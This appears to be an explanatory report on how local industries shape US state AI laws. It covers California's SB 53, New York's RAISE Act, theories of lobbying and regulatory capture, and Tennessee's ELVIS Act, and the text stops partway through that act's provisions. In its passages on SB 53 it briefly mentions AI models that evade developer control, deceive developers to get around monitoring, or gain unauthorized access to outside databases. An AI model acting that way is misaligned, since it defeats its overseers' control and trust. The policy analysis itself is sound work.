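# How Local Industries Shape US State Laws on AI Safety

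## What do state AI laws regulate, and which of them concern catastrophic risk?

States have written most US law on artificial intelligence (AI). Their statutes cover faked voices, hiring software, chatbots for children and, in three states, the risk that a very capable AI model could help cause a mass-casualty disaster. Industries that matter to a state's economy lobby on these bills, and observers often explain the results by pointing to music in Tennessee, which protects singers, AI companies in California and finance in New York. That explanation fits some kinds of AI law much better than others.

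Most AI regulation in the United States has come from the states. Congress has passed a narrow law on sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people), the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but no general AI law. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2026) advises companies to plan for 50 different regulatory frameworks. When Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed an AI bill in July 2026, he said that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation" and blamed special interests for their failure to do so (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). States also already regulate insurance, employment, elections and consumer protection, so they have to deal with AI anyway once insurers and employers start using it.

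A legislator introduces a bill in one chamber of the legislature. A committee there holds a hearing, often rewrites the text, and decides whether to send it to the full chamber for a floor vote. The bill then goes through a committee and a floor vote in the other chamber, except in Nebraska, which has only one. The governor signs or vetoes the bill, and most states require a supermajority to override a veto. Committee staff usually write an analysis that lists who supports and opposes the bill. For example, the California Assembly staff's September 2025 analysis of SB 53, a bill about the most capable AI models, listed the trade group TechNet as opposed unless lawmakers made changes.

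SB 53 was signed almost nine months after it was introduced. Many bills never become law. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, tracked two such bills in 2025. A Connecticut bill on automated decisions passed the senate but never got a vote in the house, and Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill after both chambers passed it.

### Four kinds of law

Most state AI laws that bind anyone outside government fall into four kinds.

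Laws on voice and likeness protect people against AI copies of themselves. The best-known example is Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which covers imitations of a person's voice. This group also includes laws against deepfakes, which are the most common kind of state AI law. They make up 67 of the 144 AI laws that states enacted in 2025, according to *2025 State of State AI Policy*, a yearly review by MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation.

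Laws on automated decisions cover software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. A 2024 Illinois law, for example, requires employers to tell staff and applicants when they use AI in employment decisions. Colorado passed a much broader law the same year, covering "high-risk" systems across many sectors, and then scaled it back heavily in 2026 (Brennen 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*).

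Some laws regulate a single product or profession. States are currently most active on companion chatbots, which people talk to for company. California and New York passed the first of these laws in 2025, and by July 2026 another fourteen states had followed, eight of them under full Republican control. Most of these laws require both a warning that the chatbot is not human and some protection for minors against sexual content and self-harm. Illinois has also barred licensed therapists from using AI for anything beyond supporting tasks.

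The remaining kind of law puts duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53, for instance, requires the largest of them to publish how they manage catastrophic risk.

The categories overlap. Iowa and Washington both restrict health insurers' use of AI, and those laws could be classed under automated decisions or under particular uses. Many laws also fit none of the categories. Of the 144 laws from 2025, 27 contained no mandates (such as those setting up a task force), and another 22 applied only to government's own use of AI.

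Still, duties on frontier developers differ in principle from the rest. In *The State of State AI*, Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) connect laws on particular uses with the view that the risk of AI lies more in how people use a system than in the underlying technology. On that view, the duty should fall on the hospital or lender that uses the system. Laws on frontier developers rest on the idea that a capable enough model is dangerous whoever has it, so the duty should fall on the company that trains it.

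### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic-risk law is a law aimed at AI harms on a very large scale, typically 50 or more deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The exact wording matters, and SB 53 is the natural place to look, since the other states borrowed from it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the statute, has the text. A catastrophic risk there is a "foreseeable and material risk" that the way a company builds, stores, uses or releases a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in destroying or damaging more than $1 billion worth of property. The harm has to arise from a single incident, in which the model does one of these things:

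- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out many serious harms. If a chatbot encouraged sixty teenagers to harm themselves in separate conversations over two years, that would not qualify, because it would be sixty incidents. Hiring software that treated a million applicants unfairly would not qualify either. The definition also excludes information that people could find in much the same form outside an AI model, the lawful activity of the federal government, and losses in share value.

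SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Because fixed thresholds may soon cover the wrong companies, a state department must review these definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

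Other American bills set similar thresholds. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion in damage, whereas the European Union's rules for such models also cover disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm.

Three states have enacted a catastrophic-risk law. California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Connecticut has enacted only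 one part of the same model, protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers.

### What developers have to do

The central duty is to write and publish a safety framework, which explains how the company decides whether a model is dangerous and what it does if the model is. SB 53 lists ten topics the framework must cover, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the risks from using a model inside the company. The developer must follow its own framework, review it yearly, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification.

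These laws set no minimum standard of safety. A company chooses its own thresholds and precautions, and the state can then hold it to them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends this approach on the grounds that AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed. It therefore favors starting with laws that require companies to disclose evidence. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also treats mandatory transparency as the right starting point. However, a developer with a weak framework can comply with the law just by following that framework. SB 53's preamble more or less concedes this when it says that collective safety depends in part on developers taking due care.

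California requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours. SB 53, the California law, defines these incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized also counts. The only incident that counts without any harm is a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Ziosi and colleagues mention models that have gained unauthorized access to outside databases. On a plain reading of SB 53, a developer would have to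 report such a break-in only if somebody got hurt, the damage reached catastrophic size, or the model had also deceived the developer in this way.

Whistleblower protections bar developers from punishing or silencing employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law. SB 53 protects a fairly small group, the employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, though California's general whistleblower law still protects the others. SB 53 also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel.

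The three laws differ most on audits. Illinois requires large developers to arrange a yearly third-party audit of whether they follow the law and their own published rules. California only requires developers to disclose how much outsiders took part in their risk assessments. Unlike an independent evaluation, in which outsiders test how dangerous the model itself is, an audit checks compliance, so a company with a dangerous model could pass if it followed the law and its own rules.

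In California, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company at the $500 million threshold, that maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. New York's maximum rises to $3 million for repeat violations, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50.

### "AI safety" as a label

People use "AI safety bill" for many kinds of bills. MultiState uses "AI safety laws" only for SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Gluck and colleagues sort the bills of 2025 by type and count "AI safety" (5.4 percent) separately from frontier and foundation models (2.9 percent). A California bill on children's companion chatbots, listed in Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), would require yearly risk assessments, independent audits and an "AI child safety audit report". These terms are close to those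 of a frontier law, but the bill addresses a completely different danger. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), written for a technology trade group, lists safety guardrails, chatbots and digital replicas of real people together. According to the Institute for Family Studies (2026), the Trump administration attacks both Colorado's law on automated decisions and New York's RAISE Act as "woke".

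People use "AI safety" for different concerns partly because "safety" is an ordinary word. Parents worried about a chatbot can use it as legitimately as researchers worried about bioweapons. But this makes headlines about support and opposition hard to interpret. A performers' union that backs an "AI safety bill" may well be backing protection for its members' voices, and we can't infer its view of frontier models from that.

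### How many bills and laws there are

Counts of state AI legislation differ by source. Two of the fullest come from MultiState and from Brennen, who directs a technology policy center at New York University. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) also keeps a running total for the current year. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) gives a third figure for 2025, and the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) repeats the count from the state legislatures' national association.

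| Source | Period | Bills introduced | Laws enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 2025 | 1,208 | 144 |
| Jamison and Palacios Figueroa | 2025 | over 1,000 | roughly 100 |
| Brennen | 2025 | – | 159, plus 37 on data centers |
| Gluck and colleagues | 2025, to October | 210 | around 9% |
| Free State Foundation | 2026, to March 20 | over 800 | – |
| MultiState | 2026, to March | 1,561 | – |
| Brennen | 2026, to July 1 | – | 109, plus 28 on data centers |

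Counts of state AI bills differ mainly because they define an AI bill differently. Gluck and colleagues focus on what companies will have to comply with, so they exclude criminal statutes, election rules and bills that mention AI in passing. Their total is about a sixth of MultiState's. Counts also depend on the date. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), dated November 21, reported 1,136 bills and 136 laws, and both figures were higher in the final tally.

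Legislative procedure also affects the counts of bills and laws. The RAISE Act had one number in the New York Assembly and another in the Senate, so a tracker can count it as one bill or two. The governor signed the act in 2025 and its amendment in 2026, so one policy can count as a law in both years. The two years are also not quite comparable because four legislatures (Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota) do not meet in 2026, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (2026). Three of those four considered many AI and privacy bills in 2025.

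It is hard to say whether state lawmaking is speeding up. Bill introductions clearly are, but states had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, 2026, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. The final 2026 count will be higher because the July figure predates the signing of the Illinois law and California's enactment of chatbot and digital replica bills.

The White House adviser David Sacks cited "1,200" state AI bills as evidence that each state was taking its own approach to AI, and the Institute for Family Studies replied that only a small share of such bills ever become law. Even among the 144 laws that MultiState counted for 2025, only 28 put specific mandates on private companies that develop or use AI, and only two of those, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, concerned catastrophic risk.

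Sacks wanted federal law to preempt, or override, state law. A valid federal statute prevails over any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also displace state rules on a whole subject. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it overrides any rules that California's cities and counties have adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

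## How can a local industry shape a bill, and what have statistical studies found?

An industry often gets its way in a legislature because it is a small, organized group with a lot of money at stake, while the many people who would gain from regulating it barely notice the issue. Economists and political scientists worked out most of this argument between the 1960s and the 1980s. Their theories predict different things about when an industry will win, and the record of state AI laws can help decide between them.

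### Why small groups organize and large ones do not

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that a group with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, even if every member is rational and would gain. Members of a large group get the benefit whether or not they contribute, and no single contribution changes the outcome much. Each therefore does better to let the others contribute, and the group does little or nothing. In a small group, one member may gain enough to make it worth providing the benefit alone. Olson called such a group "privileged", and he called a large group that fails to organize "latent".

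In an example with invented figures, a state with 40 million residents considers a safety rule for AI developers. The rule would cost each of five local firms $10 million a year and be worth $5 a year to each resident. The total benefit is $200 million a year and the total cost is $50 million, so the state should pass the rule.

Now suppose that a $2 million lobbying campaign would cut the bill's chance of passing from 80 percent to 40 percent. That saves each firm an expected $4 million in the first year alone, so any one of the five could pay for the entire campaign and still come out ahead. An equally effective campaign in favor of the bill would be worth $2 to each resident, or $80 million in total, and five cents from each would cover it. But no resident has a selfish reason to contribute, and even finding out that the bill exists would take more than $2 worth of time.

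Olson thought this explained why industries have so many lobbies. Most industries contain few firms, and their trade associations are small. In the metal products industry, 153 of 421 associations had fewer than 20 members. But he considered business as a whole a large latent group, with no special advantage on broad national questions. About 5 percent of the members of the National Association of Manufacturers contributed about half its money, and some observers thought its support could doom a cause. On this view, a handful of frontier developers should lobby more effectively on a frontier AI law than a state chamber of commerce, whose thousands of members each use AI a little.

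Large groups can still organize if they offer members something that outsiders don't get. The American Farm Bureau Federation grew quickly because its members got priority access to government-funded farm advisers. After an agreement restricted that help, membership kept falling, from 466,000 in 1921 to 163,000 in 1933, even though the federation was winning laws that farmers liked. Unions and professional bodies also offer benefits to members, so performers and doctors already have a lobby when an AI bill affects them. People who might die in an AI catastrophe have nothing comparable. Nonprofits do campaign on their behalf, often with donors' money, but Olson said his theory was not particularly useful for studying philanthropic groups. This limits what the theory can explain here, because those nonprofits are the main organized supporters of catastrophic-risk laws.

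### Why an industry might want regulation

Olson's argument explains who lobbies. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries often want regulation and don't only try to block it, and that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". The state can give an industry money, keep out new competitors, hold back rival products or fix prices. Butter producers, for example, would like the state to suppress margarine. In return, the industry offers politicians the votes and resources their parties need. A legislator who refuses favors to ten large industries will face ten industries working to elect someone else, while the voters who benefited from the refusals hardly know about them. People now call this idea "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used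 the phrase in the article.

Stigler tested the idea on state limits on truck weight in the early 1930s. Railroads lost business to trucks mainly on short hauls, so he expected them to fight heavy trucks hardest in states where the average rail haul was short. He expected farmers who owned trucks to favor higher limits. The railroads' role was obvious in some rules. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

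Across the 48 states, Stigler found that weight limits for four-wheel trucks were about 2,900 pounds higher for each extra 100 miles in the average rail haul, and about 3,400 pounds higher for each extra 100 trucks per 1,000 farm workers. Together with road quality, these factors accounted for half of the variation between states (R² = 0.50), but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

Stigler's similar test on occupational licensing produced weaker results. He expected states to license an occupation earlier if it had more members or if more of them lived in cities. Over half of the coefficients for the 11 occupations were not statistically significant, and he conceded that the results were not robust.

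Many economists think that Stigler went too far. An essay in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists overclaiming as the first of his article's "core weaknesses". Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes a milder version of the theory, which the economist Sam Peltzman defends. In this version, regulation can make people safer and still favor big companies, because they can handle the paperwork more easily. Peltzman's example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer and led many small banks to exit.

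This milder claim seems the right one to apply to AI laws, but the revenue thresholds in catastrophic-risk laws exempt small companies from most of the paperwork that Peltzman worries about. Stigler had noticed a similar pattern, in which small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. For example, the smallest oil refiners got import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, compared with 3.8 percent for the largest.

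### Wilson's four kinds of politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought capture theory was misguided and sent students to study regulatory agencies to test it, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*. His alternative starts by asking whether a proposed policy's benefits go to a few people or many, and whether its costs fall on a few or many. The examples in the table come from a Stanford Graduate School of Business handout, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001).

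| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing loopholes) |
| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics (river and harbor projects) | Majoritarian politics (welfare increases) |

In client politics, those who would benefit from a bill lobby for it and hardly anyone lobbies against it. A law that protects a state's singers from AI imitations looks close to this type, at least if the companies that make imitations are scattered or based elsewhere. In interest-group politics, two organized sides fight and usually bargain.

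The hypothetical safety rule belongs under entrepreneurial politics, as do most catastrophic-risk laws. Under Stigler's theory, we would expect such bills to fail. Wilson thought they could pass if a legislator, journalist or activist made the public care, often helped by a scandal or disaster. The disagreement matters because a catastrophic-risk law has to pass before a disaster to prevent it.

*Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) explains that Wilson's scheme classifies a policy change by whether it concentrates or disperses costs and benefits. An amendment can therefore move a bill from one category to another. If the sponsor of the invented rule offered the five firms protection from lawsuits in exchange for compliance, they could gain as well as lose from the bill, and might stop opposing it.

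### The threat to leave

The political scientist Charles Lindblom described how business can have power over government without lobbying. Governments depend on private companies for jobs and tax revenue, and voters punish governments for high unemployment, so politicians listen to business without being asked. Lindblom called this the "privileged position of business" in 1977, as Blokland recounts in *Politics is no Match for Business*. He took the idea further in his 1982 article "The Market as Prison". Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, summarizes its argument that many market reforms automatically bring on unemployment or a sluggish economy as a punishment, which holds back change without stopping it completely.

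Companies can punish a state by moving to another one or, less visibly, by investing less. Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, did not have to name a company that was about to leave when he vetoed the state's bill on high-risk AI in 2025. He said that it "would harm the creation of new jobs, the attraction of new business investment", according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations in States Shift to Pro-Innovation, Not Risk Mitigation*.

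This threat is especially awkward for a host state, meaning one where frontier developers have their headquarters or much of their staff. If the invented rule works by preventing a nationwide catastrophe, every American would gain $5 a year, about $1.7 billion in total. The host state has about 12 percent of the US population, so its residents would get about $200 million of that, and the rest would go to people who can't vote there.

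If the firms leave, however, the host state bears the entire loss. Suppose they bring it $1 billion a year in wages and taxes. Even if the state bore the whole $50 million cost of compliance, it would have a net gain of $150 million from the rule as long as the firms stayed. On self-interest alone, it should therefore reject the rule if it thinks passing it would raise the chance of losing the firms by more than 15 percentage points. Nationally, the jobs would just move from one state to another. A host state can thus have good selfish reasons to reject a rule whose national benefits are 34 times its costs.

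States with no frontier developers have no such jobs to lose, but they also have less reason to pass their own laws, because a host state's law would protect their residents anyway. Olson's collective action problem applies here to states as well as to people.

A firm's threat to leave the state is more credible when a rule applies only to work done there than when it covers every company that offers its model to the state's residents. In the second case, moving its headquarters wouldn't exempt the firm. It would also have to give up 40 million potential customers, which is a lot to sacrifice over $10 million a year. Legislators can't easily tell whether a firm is bluffing, though, and one that stays may still open its next office elsewhere.

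### When few people are watching

An industry's influence can depend on how much attention voters pay, which matters a great deal for technical laws. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared fights over corporate takeover rules in several European countries and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted when voters paid little attention, because politicians and journalists deferred to their expertise. That advantage shrank once the public cared.

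Voters may pay attention to one part of an AI bill and not another. They may follow whether a state will regulate dangerous AI, and an industry that opposes any regulation may lose. Hardly any of them will follow an argument about whether computing used for fine-tuning should count toward the bill's threshold. If Culpepper is right, we should expect to find industry's victories in the definitions, even in bills that passed despite its objections.

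### How an industry can act on a bill

An industry has quite a few ways to influence a bill, and some of them leave clearer traces than others:

- **Ask for a law.** A trade association can bring a draft to a friendly legislator. Bail insurers did roughly this with an AI law in Idaho.
- **Kill the bill.** Opponents can persuade a committee chair not to hold a vote, or persuade the governor to veto.
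- **Narrow the definitions.** Raising a threshold for computing power or revenue can remove most companies from a law without touching its stated purpose.
- **Win a carve-out**, a clause that exempts a named kind of law, firm or activity. Companies that already answer to a regulator can argue that the new law would duplicate the old one.
- **Import another state's text.** A company that must already follow one state's rules would rather meet the same rules elsewhere than stricter ones.
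- **Choose the enforcer.** It matters whether injured people can sue, or only the attorney general, as under California's SB 53. An industry may also prefer an agency that it already knows well.
- **Fund campaigns.** Donations can help elect sympathetic legislators, and the prospect of money going to an opponent can worry the others.

Defeats are the easiest of these to observe, but they are weak evidence of industry influence because most bills fail anyway. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* (2025) reports that states had passed 22 of 260 measures by late June 2025, close to the 9 percent that Gluck and colleagues found. Even if an industry had no influence, a prediction that every AI bill it opposed would fail would be right about nine times in ten. Changes to a bill's text are better evidence, particularly if the new wording matches what a company or trade group asked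 for in writing.

### Four predictions

Three of these predictions follow from the theories. The fourth describes what we should see if local industry does not matter much.

1. Where a local industry would gain from a bill, and the people who would pay are scattered or live in other states, the bill should pass quickly and with few votes against it.
2. Where a few local firms would pay for a benefit spread over everyone, the bill should die or lose the provisions that those firms object to. If it passes almost intact, a scandal or a visible public campaign should have come first.
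3. Among states under the same party's control, those without frontier developers should pass stricter catastrophic-risk laws than host states do.
4. If the theories are wrong, states under the same party's control should pass much the same AI laws whatever their industries are.

To test these theories, we have to judge how much attention a bill got separately from how it turned out, for example by looking at news coverage before the vote. Otherwise, any result would fit the theories, because an industry win would confirm Stigler and a loss could always be explained by public attention.

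### What explains which states pass AI laws?

The most detailed statistical study is *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (2024), by Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues. It uses the database of the National Conference of State Legislatures, which listed 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, 27 of them enacted. The main model estimates how likely a state was to pass its first AI law in a given year, and a companion model does the same for introducing a bill. The table gives some of the coefficients, with standard errors in brackets. A positive coefficient means that the factor went with more legislative activity, and we should take a coefficient seriously only if its size is at least about twice its standard error.

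| Factor | Passing a first AI law | Introducing an AI bill |
|---|---|---|
| State unemployment rate | −1.04 (0.51) | −0.41 (0.15) |
| National inflation rate | −2.51 (0.61) | −0.70 (0.36) |
| State's share of US economic activity | 0.30 (0.16) | 0.01 (0.12) |
| Democrats control the state government | 2.19 (1.23) | 0.02 (0.79) |
| Legislative professionalism | 3.45 (4.53) | 5.58 (3.41) |

Legislative professionalism, an index of legislators' pay, staff and time in session, had large positive coefficients, but they were so uncertain that the true effect could be zero. Neither income per person nor the legislature's average ideology had a significant effect in either model.

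The clearest state-level result is that an extra percentage point of unemployment was associated with about 65 percent lower odds of passing a first AI law. Parinandi and colleagues suspect that legislators feared looking indifferent to jobs. The result would also fit Lindblom's theory, which implies that politicians are most careful with business when jobs are scarce.

I would not put much weight on either reading, however.

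The data include 2020, when the pandemic raised unemployment and cut short many legislative sessions. The inflation result is weaker still, because inflation is measured as a single national figure for each year, so the model can't separate its effect from those of other national changes over those few years. The main model also uses 15 factors to explain at most 27 laws, so its estimate for Democratic control is compatible with anything from slightly lower odds of passing a law to odds about a hundred times higher.

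Parinandi and colleagues also analyzed 3,003 votes by individual legislators and found a clearer effect of party. Republicans were about 16 percentage points less likely to vote yes on bills that protect consumers from AI (84 percent versus 99.8 percent). Conservative legislators were also less likely to vote yes on these bills, even after the model accounted for party. On other AI bills, mostly about economic development, neither party nor ideology had a consistent effect.

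Even so, most Republicans voted for the consumer bills that reached the floor. Bills that go to a final vote usually pass, so these votes can't show which bills died in committee or what sponsors gave up to get the others out. According to the theories, industry has most of its influence at those earlier stages.

Two studies for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, use a different method, qualitative comparative analysis. It scores each state on several conditions and searches for combinations that go with an outcome. It does not produce the usual coefficients or significance tests.

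*Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) examined 385 AI bills to see which states introduced many of them. High numbers of bills were associated with two combinations of traits: a Democratic-leaning electorate with a younger population, and high income with a Democratic governor. Six states had both combinations: California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey, New York and Washington. These include all three states with catastrophic-risk laws, so party and income alone predict fairly well which states passed them. However, the study did not measure industry, and the other three states have not passed such a law.

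The follow-up, *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to measuring industry. It tracked 386 bills up to October 2025 and added an index of the business environment, including investment, local banks and entrepreneurship, and an index of workforce skills, including the share of jobs in high-tech industries.

The strongest pattern among states that did not pass bills was a weak business environment. If business mainly blocked AI laws, we would expect the opposite. Denford and colleagues suggest that companies supply expert testimony and help improve drafts. Stigler would probably have explained the pattern by saying that companies were getting laws they wanted.

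Bills also tended not to pass in high-income states with Democratic-leaning voters. Denford and colleagues speculate that powerful technology companies in these states persuade legislators to slow bills down, but they have no data on lobbying. They also suggest that more bills stall in rich states because those states introduce so many.

There are other reasons for caution. The analysis of passage pools every kind of AI bill, though passage rates varied widely between kinds. States passed 38.6 percent of the bills on responsible governance, many of which concern how government operates, but only 15.5 percent of those on transparency and trust. Of the transparency bills, 80 percent were still pending, so for that group the study mostly explains why bills are delayed. Finally, a state could score highly on the business index for its banks and startups even if it had no AI companies.

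### Evidence on lobbying

There is less research on lobbying itself. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. They received 129 replies to 7,355 invitations, and no replies came from California or Texas. When asked whom legislators should listen to on AI, Republicans ranked private companies one standard deviation higher than Democrats did. This suggests that an industry's influence depends partly on which party is in power, so party and industry may not be entirely separate explanations.

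Jacobson and colleagues also traced four AI laws through committee hearings and floor votes. In Idaho in 2019, the head of the American Bail Coalition, which represents bail insurers, was central to drafting a law on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. Such software threatens the insurers' business, since people released without bail don't need to buy bail bonds. The draft required proof that the software was free of bias. Legislators objected, and the sponsor settled for public access to the data and documents behind the software. The amended bill passed unanimously. This is fairly strong evidence for the first prediction, because we know who helped write the bill and why they wanted it.

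By contrast, Colorado passed its 2021 law on insurers' use of AI despite industry opposition. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents testified against the bill or asked for major changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. The vote split along party lines, and a well-organized industry with concentrated costs lost to the majority party. However, the law only required insurers to test their own systems and report the results, without enforcement. An Olson-style account can explain these mild terms but has trouble explaining the vote. All four bills became law, so these cases don't show how often industries kill bills.

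Staffing may matter more for how bills get written than for whether they pass. In *State Capture* (2019), the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez studied model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a network of companies and mostly conservative state legislators. He found that legislators with less staff and time relied more on these bills. If the same holds for AI, an industry should find it easiest to get its own wording into bills in states with part-time legislatures.

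None of the statistical studies of state AI laws measures industry presence directly. Stigler measured it state by state for railroads and trucks. A similar study of AI would need the number of AI jobs in each state, or a record of which companies lobbied on which bills. Even with good data, a regression could not yet separate the effect of hosting developers on catastrophic-risk laws from the effects of party and income, because only three states have passed such a law. The more promising method is to follow individual bills from draft to draft and compare the changes with what companies asked for.

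## Why did Tennessee's law on AI voice cloning pass without a vote against?

Tennessee's ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security) had no organized opponent with much influence in Nashville. The music industry asked for the law, the companies it threatened were mostly based in other states, and legislators added exemptions after film studios and technology groups complained.

### From a recording studio to a honky-tonk

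Governor Bill Lee, a Republican, announced the bill on January 10, 2024, at a historic recording studio in Nashville. According to WPLN's *Tennessee proposal aims to protect musicians from AI voice impersonation*, Mitch Glazier, head of the record labels' trade group, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), in effect acted as master of ceremonies. He spent nearly five minutes naming the record companies, institutions and musicians in the room. The industry was still worried about a fake duet between Drake and The Weeknd that had gone viral the previous spring.

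Lee's office made an economic case for the bill. Music supports more than 61,617 jobs in Tennessee and adds $5.8 billion to its GDP, according to the Tennessee Governor's Office's *Tennessee First in the Nation to Address AI Impact on Music Industry* (2024). The $5.8 billion is only about 1 percent of the state's economy, but Tennessee ranks first in the country for music employment and has more than 68,000 songwriters, according to *State Rep. Jeremy Faison's Capitol Report*, a newsletter from the chairman of the House Republican caucus. Songwriters outnumber music jobs, so many voters who write songs must earn their living some other way.

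The majority leaders of both chambers, William Lamberth in the House and Jack Johnson in the Senate, sponsored the bill. Open States' *HB 2091*, a record built from the legislature's own data, shows that Lamberth filed it on January 24, the House passed it 93–0 on March 4, and the Senate passed it 30–0 on March 7. LegiScan's *Votes* has the same totals. The House has 99 seats and the Senate has 33, so a few members did not vote. Governor Lee signed the bill on March 21 at Robert's Western World, a honky-tonk in downtown Nashville. That was 57 days after Lamberth filed it, while California's SB 53 took almost nine months.

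The unanimous vote is weaker evidence of industry power than it looks, because legislatures pass many uncontroversial bills this way. Kruesi (2024), in *Country music heartland Tennessee becomes first state to protect musicians from AI*, called this level of bipartisan agreement "a shocking anomaly" because the Republican supermajority and the Democrats fought so often. However, Faison's newsletter reports that in the same week the House also unanimously passed a bill on overdose drugs in schools and another keeping crime victims' addresses confidential.

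Johnson, the Senate sponsor, said at a 2025 symposium that the bill "was brought to us by the industry," according to Vanderbilt Law School's *The State of State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). "We worked with them, and there were challenges along the way," Johnson added.

The industry also supplied most of the witnesses. At a House subcommittee hearing on February 13, legislators heard from an RIAA lobbyist, a board member of the Nashville Songwriters Association International (NSAI) and the singer and actor Chrissy Metz. Two weeks later, songwriters and recording artists testified to both chambers' commerce committees. Two of them, Natalie Grant and Matt Maher, were governors of the Nashville chapter of the Recording Academy, which runs the Grammy Awards. Nearly 60 music advocates met with legislators the same day. The Gospel Music Association (2024) credits NSAI, the Recording Academy, the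 RIAA and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA with organizing these meetings. All four belong to the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition that lobbies on AI and the arts.

The state and the industry shared personnel. Gebre Waddell chaired the Tennessee Entertainment Commission and was also national secretary and treasurer of the Recording Academy. The governor's office listed the commission, a state body, among the "industry groups" that supported the bill.

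### What the act covers

The ELVIS Act amends a 1984 law that grew out of a long court fight over who could use Elvis Presley's name and likeness after his death. The older law gave everyone a right of publicity, which covered their name, photograph and likeness and could pass to their heirs. It applied only to commercial uses (Rodgers, 2025, *All Shook Up*). It also left out voices, which Rothman (2024), in *Tennessee Legislature Sends Right of Publicity Bill to Governor's Desk*, finds surprising in a state with such a large recording industry.

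The enacted text, the Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 588* (2024), adds voice to the list. It defines a voice as a sound that is "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether real or simulated. As MultiState points out, the act never mentions artificial intelligence, so the definition covers human impersonators as well as machines.

Adding the word "voice" may have changed less than the publicity suggested. Several other states already protected voices, and Rothman thinks that Tennessee's judge-made law probably did too. The bigger change was to who can be liable. Under the act, people can sue anyone who does one of these things without permission:

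- uses their name, photograph, voice or likeness to advertise, sell or raise funds;
- publishes, performs or otherwise makes available to the public their voice or likeness, knowing that they did not authorize it;
- supplies a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce the photograph, voice or likeness of a particular, identifiable person, knowing that the person did not authorize it.

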